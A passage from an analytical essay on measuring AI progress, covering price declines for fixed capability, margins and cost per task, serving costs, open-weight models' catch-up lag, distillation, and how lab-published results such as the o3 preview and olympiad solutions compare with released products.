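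Studies of the whole market find much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how price varies with capability across all models on sale, then tracked the price of equal capability month by month. That price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an interval from 10% to 59%. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found a decline of about 70% a year on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models.

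| Estimate | What the price buys | Annual decline |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest non-reasoning model with a given score | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run, on models that offer good value | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | A benchmark question, on the cheapest model with a given score | 13-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens of equal quality on one marketplace | About 3.3-fold |
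| Zhu | Tokens of equal capability, across all models on sale | About 1.7-fold |

The results at the top and bottom of the table are compatible because Roodman and Bye track the lowest price at each score, while Zhu's index includes many models that a buyer looking for the lowest price would ignore. A buyer who needs one fixed ability and can change models freely will see a price drop closer to the 13-fold decline. A market-wide index is better for measuring how much cheaper AI has become for customers in general.

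Both market-wide studies found that companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. According to Zhang and colleagues, sellers of closed models changed a posted price in fewer than one in twenty months. In Zhu's data, the prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. Half of the index's decline came in two months, February and September 2025, as models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano joined the sample. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

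Prices fall mainly when a new model goes on sale, so a release lag makes price drops show up later on a price chart, just as it makes capability gains show up later on a capability chart.

### Production cost and profit margin

A price covers the cost of running the model and the seller's gross margin, the share of the price left after that cost:

price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

If a company cuts its price from $10 to $2 per million tokens while its gross margin falls from 60% to 20%, its production cost falls from $4 ($10 × 0.4) to $1.60 ($2 × 0.8). The price falls 5-fold, but the cost falls only 2.5-fold. A forecaster who attributed the whole price decline to technical progress would overestimate that progress by a factor of two.

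Shrinking margins can't sustain a long decline in prices. A seller that gives up a 60% margin can lower its price 2.5-fold, but only once. Prices that fall 13-fold a year for three years fall about 2,200-fold in total. Companies can also sell below cost, and one reader of Roodman and Bye's article suspected that the curve would be much flatter if it included AI companies' losses. But selling at half of cost would add only another factor of two.

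Margins may matter more in the first months after a model reaches a new score. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors offer it too. Part of the steep early price decline would then come from lost pricing power.

Outsiders seldom know a seller's margin, so Gundlach and colleagues estimated its effect indirectly. Any company with the hardware can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep the price close to cost. The researchers attributed the difference between the decline for all models and the slower decline for open-weight models to competition. They then allowed for hardware, whose cost for a given performance falls by 30% a year, and attributed the rest to better algorithms. In their results, the total is the product of the three factors:

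| Benchmark | Total annual decline | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Mock mathematics competition | 11.7-fold | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

Prices fell more than twice as fast for mathematics as for science, but the part of the decline due to algorithmic progress was almost the same for both. On these figures, competition explains the whole difference.

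The division is uncertain, as the 90% interval for the algorithmic factor on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The result also depends on including only models that were good value when they came out. With every open-weight model in the sample, the factor is 0.85, which would mean that algorithms got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers aim for qualities such as speed rather than a cheap benchmark score.

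"Algorithms" is also a broad category that includes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that a developer can cut the computation per answer to a tenth by using 10 to 100 times as much in training. When a lab makes this trade, the price of an answer falls, but some of the cost has only moved from serving the model to training it.

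### Price per token and cost per task

A lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper, because newer models often generate more tokens per task. At $10 per million tokens, a task that takes 20,000 tokens costs $0.20. At $2 per million, a task that takes 150,000 tokens costs $0.30. The price of the task has risen by half even though the price per token has fallen by 80%. If the margins in the earlier example apply, the company's own cost per task has tripled, from $0.08 to $0.24.

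The more expensive run may still be better value. If the old model solves half of its tasks and the new one solves 90%, a solved task costs $0.40 with the old model and about $0.33 with the new one. Higher reasoning effort, covered in the previous section, also raises both the price of a run and its chance of success.

Price per token can also mislead in the other direction, by rising while the cost of a given capability falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 got a similar score with about 5 million, an 8.6-fold reduction. Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell only about 3-fold, because each token from GPT-5.2 cost nearly three times as much.

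The difference between the price per token and the full cost of running a benchmark mattered less before reasoning models. Epoch AI compared the two for six of its 2025 trends, and the largest gap was between a 400-fold annual fall in the price per token and a 200-fold annual fall in the cost of the whole test.

For recent models, the evidence on cost per task is mixed. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen after adjusting for quality. But Zhu had only one set of token counts, from July or August 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. The sample also included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch's data, so it can't test the 13-fold estimate. Roodman and Bye's figure is better evidence for forecasts about benchmark-like tasks. For open-ended work, a customer also pays for retries and for someone to check the result, and these costs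 may fall much more slowly.

### How serving costs keep large models off the market

A lab pays for training once but for serving every time someone uses the model. A larger model usually costs more per token, so a lab that expects many customers has a reason to train a small model for longer.

Suppose a lab can train a large model for $20 million, or spend $200 million to train a smaller, equally capable model that costs a tenth as much to run. If serving customers with the large model would cost $1 billion, the smaller one saves $900 million for an extra $180 million in training. If only the lab's staff will use the model, and running the large one would cost $10 million, the large one is cheaper overall. Public models therefore tend to be small for their ability, and a lab's best internal model may be larger than anything it sells, even without the chip shortage described earlier.

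When OpenAI did sell a very large model, GPT-4.5, it charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's expensive GPT-4.5 might vanish from the API, leaving developers in limbo*. OpenAI attributed the price to the model's size and the computation it required, and said from the start that GPT-4.5 wouldn't replace GPT-4o.

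GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, and OpenAI scheduled the end of API access for 14 July. In its notice, which a user copied into the forum thread *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, OpenAI mentions the need to balance support for current models with work on the next ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* recommends GPT-4.1 or o3 for most uses, both priced at $2 per million input tokens.

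GPT-4.5 may have had problems besides its high cost. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI was alarmed to find it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models. GPT-4.5 was also not a reasoning model, and Epoch AI finds that the best scores of non-reasoning models rose by only 6 ECI points a year, compared with 14 for reasoning models. Customers would have had little reason to pay 30 times GPT-4o's input price if cheaper models could do valuable tasks better.

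GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and OpenAI probably trained it with less computation than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. This is an outside estimate from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI found a better use for its chips. From about September 2024, new post-training methods let labs reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the old post-training. Applying the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI had while it was losing customers to rivals.

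Epoch AI thinks lower serving costs were probably a further motive but questions how much they mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a larger model and distilled it into a cheap one. Although the final training run got smaller, Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Did GPT-5 show that progress was slowing?

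Many people were disappointed with GPT-5. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford collected early opinions from testers he trusted and reported a consensus that the model was an incremental improvement. The mathematician Daniel Litt, for example, noticed no improvement over earlier models when he used it for mathematics. To some commentators, GPT-5 seemed to confirm that scaling was dead, because it was a flagship model that broke the pattern of ever-larger training runs.

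The index scores were also a little disappointing. GPT-5 had an ECI of 150, about three points higher than o3's. At the trend of 14 points a year, the 16 weeks between them would have added just over four. But o3's interval alone is three points wide, so the shortfall could easily be noise. GPT-5.2 added another 3.7 points by December, again slightly slower than the trend.

Scores rose faster after this slow period. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, lists the best score in late 2026 as 174. That is 24 points above GPT-5 after about 16 months, or roughly 18 points a year. Extending the line from o3 through GPT-5 would have given a forecast of about 163.

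The disappointment with GPT-5 was therefore poor evidence that frontier progress was slowing. OpenAI hadn't done a much larger training run for GPT-5, so the model couldn't show what one would achieve. OpenAI also already had a model that was stronger in at least one respect, the experimental olympiad model it had announced less than three weeks before GPT-5's release. People who expected a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were judging a product that OpenAI had built quickly, on a smaller scale and with a different method.

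Some of the pessimism was justified, though. If GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller rival, extra pretraining alone was giving poor returns in early 2025, at least for that skill. The later scores also don't prove that labs returned to very large models. Better post-training could explain them too, and we can't tell the two apart from an index score.

### Cheap models and frontier models

Current prices show why a forecaster should chart cheap models and frontier models separately. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol for complex coding and professional work at $2 per million input tokens (OpenAI, 2026). Sol is near the top of OpenAI's range, below the more expensive GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was later listed at the same price. A chart of price per token therefore can't distinguish the two models, although Sol is more than a year newer.

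GPT-5.6 Luna answers a GPQA Diamond question for $0.0004. The same amount pays for 200 input tokens on Sol, or about 150 words, and no output. Luna's price shows how far the cost of a 75% score has fallen since January 2025, but it doesn't show how hard a problem Sol or Astra can solve.

The two series can even move in opposite directions. While the price of a fixed score was falling 5- to 10-fold a year, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model was rising 3- to 18-fold a year. When they controlled for the cost of running the test, the yearly improvement among good-value models on GPQA Diamond was about half as large. The effect was much smaller on the mathematics and coding benchmarks.

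*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices per token halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. These rates track prices within each class of model without holding capability fixed, so they can't replace the estimates in the table above.

Price data are a good measure of how fast a known ability becomes affordable. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model charges $50,000 for the job. If the price fell 5-fold a year, the job would cost $2,000 two years later. At 10-fold a year it would cost $500, and at 13-fold about $300.

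The slowing that Roodman and Bye found changes this forecast. If the quarterly decline slows evenly from 66% to 32% over the two years, the price falls about 350-fold, to roughly $140. After that, it falls less than half as fast as the 13-fold average implies. A company planning around a new ability should therefore expect most of the savings early.

A price forecast needs a starting date and a starting price, so it can begin only once someone sells a model with the ability in question. It also assumes that the cheaper model can do the same work. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere and seem more brittle, so the price of reliable work probably falls more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

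## Are open-weight models a cleaner record?

A company that sells a model through an API controls its settings and filters and can change or withdraw it at any time, but it gives up most of this control if it publishes the weights. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that providers can't alter or retire an open-weight model once people are using it. An evaluator can therefore run a 2023 model with 2026 tools and know that any change in its score comes from the tools.

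*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese company's model. Staff downloaded the weights, ran the model on CAISI's servers with its reasoning setting at maximum, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to rule out configuration errors. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat such a test without being restricted by a rate limit or a company's filter.

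Published weights also reveal a model's size, which helps outsiders estimate how much computation went into training it. Epoch AI labels its estimate for DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, "confident" and its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative".

Evaluators still make choices that affect the score. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores each parameter less precisely, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

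The weights don't show what data a model was trained on, either. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models published with their training data and code. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether a model's training data included a benchmark's questions.

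### How to calculate catch-up lag

To find how far open-weight models are behind, an analyst takes an open model's score and looks for the first closed model, one whose weights its maker keeps private, that scored at least as high:

catch-up lag = date the open weights came out − date a closed model first reached that score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using the Progress Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Like the ECI, the index uses item response theory, and it shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*. On 4 November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337 on the index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December, no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

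Like the release lag, the catch-up lag grows daily until a better model comes out. Suppose a new open model appears every three months and always matches a closed model that is three months old. The lag is then three months on each release day, almost six months just before the next release, and 4.5 months on average. An estimate made on release days will therefore be shorter than one averaged over all days, even with the same models and scores.

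The gap in points rises and falls in the same way. In Epoch's table, Kimi K2.5 was 6.0 ECI points behind the best closed model at its release on 27 January 2026. By 5 March, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had widened the gap to 9.5 points. Kimi K2.6 cut it to 6.1 on 20 April, and GPT-5.5 Pro widened it to 7.8 three days later. Mozilla reports a gap of five points on 1 September, but a single day's figure can't show that open models are catching up.

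### Scores that no open model has matched yet

On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic had released it on 9 November, so it had gone unmatched for 24 days. Its catch-up lag is unknown but must be longer than that, which makes it what statisticians call a censored observation. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive.

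Leaving out closed-model records that open models haven't yet matched understates the average lag. Suppose open models match half of all closed records after four months and the other half after ten, so the true average is seven. Among records set in the last eight months, only the four-month cases can be complete, so the average completed lag is four. Counting each unfinished wait at its current length also understates the average. Survival analysis is a better method for forecasters because it treats a wait of "24 days so far" as a lower limit.

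Most published estimates avoid the problem by looking backwards. They measure how long ago closed models were at the level of the best available open model, which doesn't require waiting. But a forecaster who wants to know when an open model will match Fable 5.2 has to look forwards, and past lags are a good guide only if the lag is stable. In *Prediction*, Dborin used a chart of backward-looking lags to predict that a frontier open model would come out on 3 December 2026. On that day, the best open model was three months behind by Raschka's measure.

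### Why do estimates range from two months to ten?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had been behind by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. Its next estimate, for 1 January to 28 May 2026, was four months, or 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

The lag depends heavily on what counts as a match. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it resamples the benchmark data many times and refits the index each time. An open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. If Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag would be six months instead of four.

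The 8-point gap supports the stricter rule, because it represents about seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. Four months is therefore better read as the shortest lag the data allow than as a typical one.

Several groups measured the same two open models, both released in spring 2026, and their results show how much the choice of test matters. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) compared its own results with those DeepSeek had published. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models, looks for the earliest closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran most of their tests themselves for *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

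| Open model | What the test covers | Closed model it matched | Catch-up lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months | CAISI, from DeepSeek's data |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
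| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects, some tests private | GPT-5 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Agent tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | Several subjects, some tests private | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
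| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |

The lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro varies fourfold, although the weights and release date are the same in every row. Mozilla used METR's time horizons to estimate a lag of about 4.4 months for open models in general, which is in the middle of that range.

### Tuning to public benchmarks

Part of the difference probably comes from developers training towards well-known tests. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in spring 2026 were 8 to 10 months behind closed models on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The lag is the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. Epoch also warns that its four-month estimate may be too short because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

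CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro fit this explanation. On GPQA Diamond, a public science exam, the model scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick the tests that made the model look bad.

However, the private tests are also harder. Both models are near the top of the public science and mathematics tests, where a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in score. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did poorly on CAISI's public set of hacking challenges, scoring an estimated 32% against 46% for Opus 4.6. Tuning can't explain that result, so some of the gap between public and private tests must come from their subject and difficulty.

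Private benchmarks may overstate how far open models lag behind closed ones. To keep their questions secret, evaluators often run open models through a third-party host instead of the developer's own servers, and the host's mistakes may lower the models' scores. OpenAI also had access to some FrontierMath questions, which may have helped closed models on that test. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running the weights itself, and still found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by eight months.

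The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on which version of the closed model is tested. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off. That is a sensible way to measure what the models can do, but the public can't buy those versions. A buyer comparing products would find a smaller gap in the skills that the safeguards block.

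For a forecaster interested in general ability, six to eight months is a better estimate than four for the first half of 2026. It agrees with CAISI's results for both models, with Epoch's stricter rule, and roughly with the private benchmarks.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They divide the history into early scaling, reasoning and agents, and use different benchmarks for each era because old ones become outdated. In each era, a leading lab takes the lead with a new method, then other developers work out the method and catch up. An open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning era, and Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which they count as the start of the agent era.

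The cycles are plausible, but the halving depends on three cases and on which model is counted as the first in each. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the agent benchmarks, and open models needed six months to pass it. If the era had begun with GPT-5.2, the lag would have fallen by about 30% from the previous era rather than by nearly half.

The measured lag for reasoning models depends just as much on the tests used. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, meaning it matched the level closed models had reached when OpenAI released o1-preview. On Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, the first R1 still scored 12 points below o1-preview, and an updated version closed the gap only in May. The lag behind o1-preview is therefore 4.3 months by Raschka's estimate and 8.5 months on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks.

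The choice of starting date can reverse the trend. On the Intelligence Index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and has narrowed greatly since. R1 came out a month later and was much closer to the frontier. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around R1 and has since grown on both public and private tests.

Cybersecurity gives the clearest evidence of a shorter lag, because AISI has used similar tests throughout. It measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model matched one Anthropic had released in June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July.

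Raschka's newest figures also show a wide difference between countries. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, almost three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days. The lag of open models thus depends on the few companies that currently lead in open weights, most of them Chinese, and it could double if one of them changed its release policy.

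### Publishing the weights is also a choice

Companies that have published weights don't always keep doing so. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba, one of the most prolific open-weight developers, had launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights. Alibaba had done the same with Qwen3-Max in September 2025. If it now releases weights only for smaller models, its line on a chart of open models will flatten even if its best models keep improving.

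A chart limited to open-weight models can miss large gains by a developer. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, scores about 133 on the ECI. A year later, Meta released Muse Spark, which scores 155, as an API model. The chart would leave out this increase of about 22 points, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

When a lab switches from closed to open weights, it creates a spurious jump in the open-weight trend. Mozilla reports that a major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026. If a company releases the weights of a model it has already been selling for six months, the open frontier rises that day even though the model isn't new.

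A closed model isn't always stronger than its developer's earlier open-weight models. Qwen3-Max has an ECI of 144.9, slightly below the 145.8 of an open-weight model that Alibaba had published two months earlier. The interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 140 to 159, so it's unclear which model is stronger, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that every closed model represents progress missing from the open-weight record.

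Even a company that intends to release a model's weights may sell access to the model first. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights for 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The model's catch-up lag is 52 days if measured to the launch and 64 if measured to the promised weights date. Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3, which it launched on 16 July with the weights due by 27 July (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*).

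The date the weights were released is the right one for questions about who can run or modify a model without permission. The launch date is better for judging how far a developer has progressed, though the developer's staff had the model even earlier. Open-weight companies have release lags too, and they may change a model before publishing it, as Moonshot did when it removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

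### Training on closed models' outputs

An open-weight developer can train its model to imitate a closed model's answers, a form of distillation. This can shorten the catch-up lag considerably, because the developer doesn't have to work out for itself how to produce good answers.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3. The public evidence is indirect. Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but scored 32% on a test of writing working attacks on the Chrome browser, where the leading American models scored 76%. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so a developer copying Claude's answers would get few examples of that skill.

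The weak hacking score has other explanations. Closed models improved unusually fast at hacking in April 2026, so any open model a few months behind would have shown a large gap that summer. GLM-5.2 also doesn't follow the pattern. CAISI found its cybersecurity skills comparable to those of a model from February 2026 but its overall ability comparable to that of one from December 2025, so hacking was one of its stronger areas. The timing also limits the accusation. Export controls left Fable 5 available for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 launched, which is enough to collect many answers but not much time to train on them.

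If distillation is common, open models are less useful as an independent check on closed ones. A developer can imitate a closed model only after gaining access to it, usually at its public release. If the closed labs held back their best models for longer, open-weight developers would lose their best source of examples. Both public trends would then slow while the capability frontier kept rising, and a forecaster might wrongly take their agreement as confirmation that progress had slowed.

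Distillation also distorts comparisons of training computation, which are one of the main attractions of open models. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took about a seventh of the computation used for GPT-5, which CAISI found it matched. Without distillation, this would suggest a large gain in efficiency over eight months. But if a model has learned from another model's answers, the total leaves out the computation spent on that other model.

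### The distance to the capability frontier

An open-weight model is usually behind a public closed model, which was itself in use inside its lab before release. The two delays add up:

distance to the capability frontier = catch-up lag + release lag of the closed model it matched

The best open model is 7.5 to 9.5 months behind the capability frontier if the catch-up lag is six to eight months and the release lag is six weeks, as it was before partners got Mythos Preview. At 14 ECI points a year, that is about 9 to 11 points. If the release lag were seven months, as it was for GPT-4, the best open model would be 13 to 15 months behind.

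The catch-up lag can shrink even when open-weight developers are not catching up. Suppose they stay nine months behind the capability frontier while closed labs lengthen their release lag from one month to four. The catch-up lag, measured from the closed labs' releases, falls from eight months to five.

Cloutier and colleagues consider this objection to their own result and reply that long release delays are not new. The delay was 218 days for GPT-4 and at most about 114 days for Mythos, counting to the release of Fable. But they measure catch-up times from other models, including o1-preview and Opus 4.5, whose release delays are unknown. The reply therefore doesn't establish how much of the narrowing reflects faster progress by open-weight developers.

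Open models are most useful for setting a lower limit on the capability frontier. This limit is most reliable when an independent evaluator has run the weights on private tests, since a score on a public benchmark may partly reflect tuning. GLM-5.2's results in June 2026 show that the frontier was at least that high by then. Because GPT-5.2 performed about as well, OpenAI must have had that capability by December 2025, and probably some weeks earlier.

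## Do research papers show the frontier earlier than products do?

A lab can publish results from a model that outsiders can't use, revealing a capability before selling it. These results raise the known lower limit on the capability frontier, sometimes months before a product or an open-weight model reaches the same level. But the lab decides which results to publish and how much computation to use for them, and it often leaves out the cost and the failed attempts. Many of these results now appear in blog posts or live demonstrations rather than formal papers.

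### The two versions of o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, together with its scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but had been hard for AI models. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the puzzles, had tested the unreleased model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results on 100 puzzles that the foundation keeps private. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7%. With 1,024 attempts, which took about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

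OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days after announcing it. ARC Prize tested the released version and reported much lower scores than for the announced version in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Version of o3 | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
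| Released, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% | $1.22, on the harder ARC-AGI-2 |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% | $2.52, on the harder ARC-AGI-2 |
| Released, April 2025 | High effort | Too few answers to score | Not given |

The two versions shared a name, but OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that they were different models. The released one could handle images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It also offered customers less computation than the preview had used. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for training, but didn't train the released model on them directly. ARC Prize allows this training, but it hadn't tested a preview without it, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the training had raised the score.

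A forecaster who plotted both the preview and the released version as "o3" would see the score fall 23 percentage points in four months. Plotting only the preview's score at the April release date would overstate the capability customers could buy.

Incomplete testing makes the high-effort results easy to misread. The released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles at this setting and got 82% of those right, which seems close to the preview's best score. But the answers that came back first were more often correct, and models using less computation had also tended to fail the missing puzzles. Counting every missing answer as wrong would give about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard and expected fuller testing to lower the accuracy.

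The preview's costs are also uncertain, because o3 had no price when ARC Prize tested it. ARC Prize used another model's price per token, which put a six-attempt run on 400 public puzzles at $6,677 (Willison, 2024). In March 2025, it switched to o1-pro's price, which raised the figure to $66,772. In December 2025, it adopted o3-pro's price, at which the run would cost about $8,900, though its table still lists the March figure.

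The cost estimate for the largest run on the private puzzles has also changed. It was roughly $30,000 a puzzle in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* and is now $4,560. A forecaster who compared the two figures would find an 85% fall in cost, although both describe the same run.

Even at the lower price, 1,024 attempts cost about 900 times the $5 that ARC Prize had paid people to solve a puzzle. The preview was good evidence of what OpenAI could do with a very large amount of computation in December 2024, but it didn't reliably indicate what customers would get the following April.

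### The 2025 mathematical olympiad

OpenAI's olympiad result of July 2025 came from another unreleased model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model solved five of the six problems, for 35 of 42 points. It worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without the internet or other tools, and three former medallists marked its proofs. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's team had extended the model's thinking time from minutes to hours.

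The announcement came unusually soon after OpenAI developed the capability, so for a short time outsiders knew nearly as much about the company's best mathematical performance as its staff did. In a statement reproduced by Willison, an OpenAI researcher wrote that lab staff "usually know where frontier capabilities are months before anyone else". But this result used recently developed techniques and surprised many people inside the company.

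The public still couldn't use the olympiad model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) quotes Jerry Tworek of OpenAI as saying that a public release was possible by the end of the year. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 that December, but one can't tell from the name whether it descended from the olympiad model.

Google DeepMind's model also solved five problems, and the olympiad's graders marked its work. The faster variant that subscribers got on 1 August reached only bronze-medal level in Google's tests. Charting this product with the gold-medal score would repeat the mistake of treating the two versions of o3 as one.

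Six problems are also too few to measure reliability. Five correct answers out of six are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to almost 100% on similar problems. Critics quoted by The Decoder objected that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the model's architecture, training data or costs. The result showed that a general-purpose model could solve olympiad problems by July 2025, but customers couldn't tell from it how often a product would succeed or what a solution would cost.

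### Why the number of attempts matters

In early August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. No one had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least ten years. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI used an internal version of its next major model, Astra, and spent less than $2,000 on each problem. He also noticed that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving.

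If the number of problems tried isn't known, ten solutions could come from very different models. A model that solves half the problems it tries needs to try about 20 to produce ten solutions, while one that solves 2% needs to try about 500. In *OpenAI, updated*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500. Persiflage didn't know how well informed the source was but thought the figure plausible.

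The cost depends on the same number:

cost per solved problem = cost per attempt × problems tried / problems solved

If OpenAI had tried 500 problems at $2,000 each, it would have spent $1 million, or $100,000 per solution. The published figure of less than $2,000 would then be the cost of one successful attempt, and a buyer would have to expect to pay about 50 times as much for a new result of this kind.

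The October release was much larger. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematical problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). This time it gave the number of problems it had tried, about 4,000. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), which makes them better evidence of the model's own ability than results that needed many rounds of human guidance.

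The model solved or made progress on 372 of 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9.3%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. If only full solutions count, the model succeeded on about 234 problems, or 5.9%.

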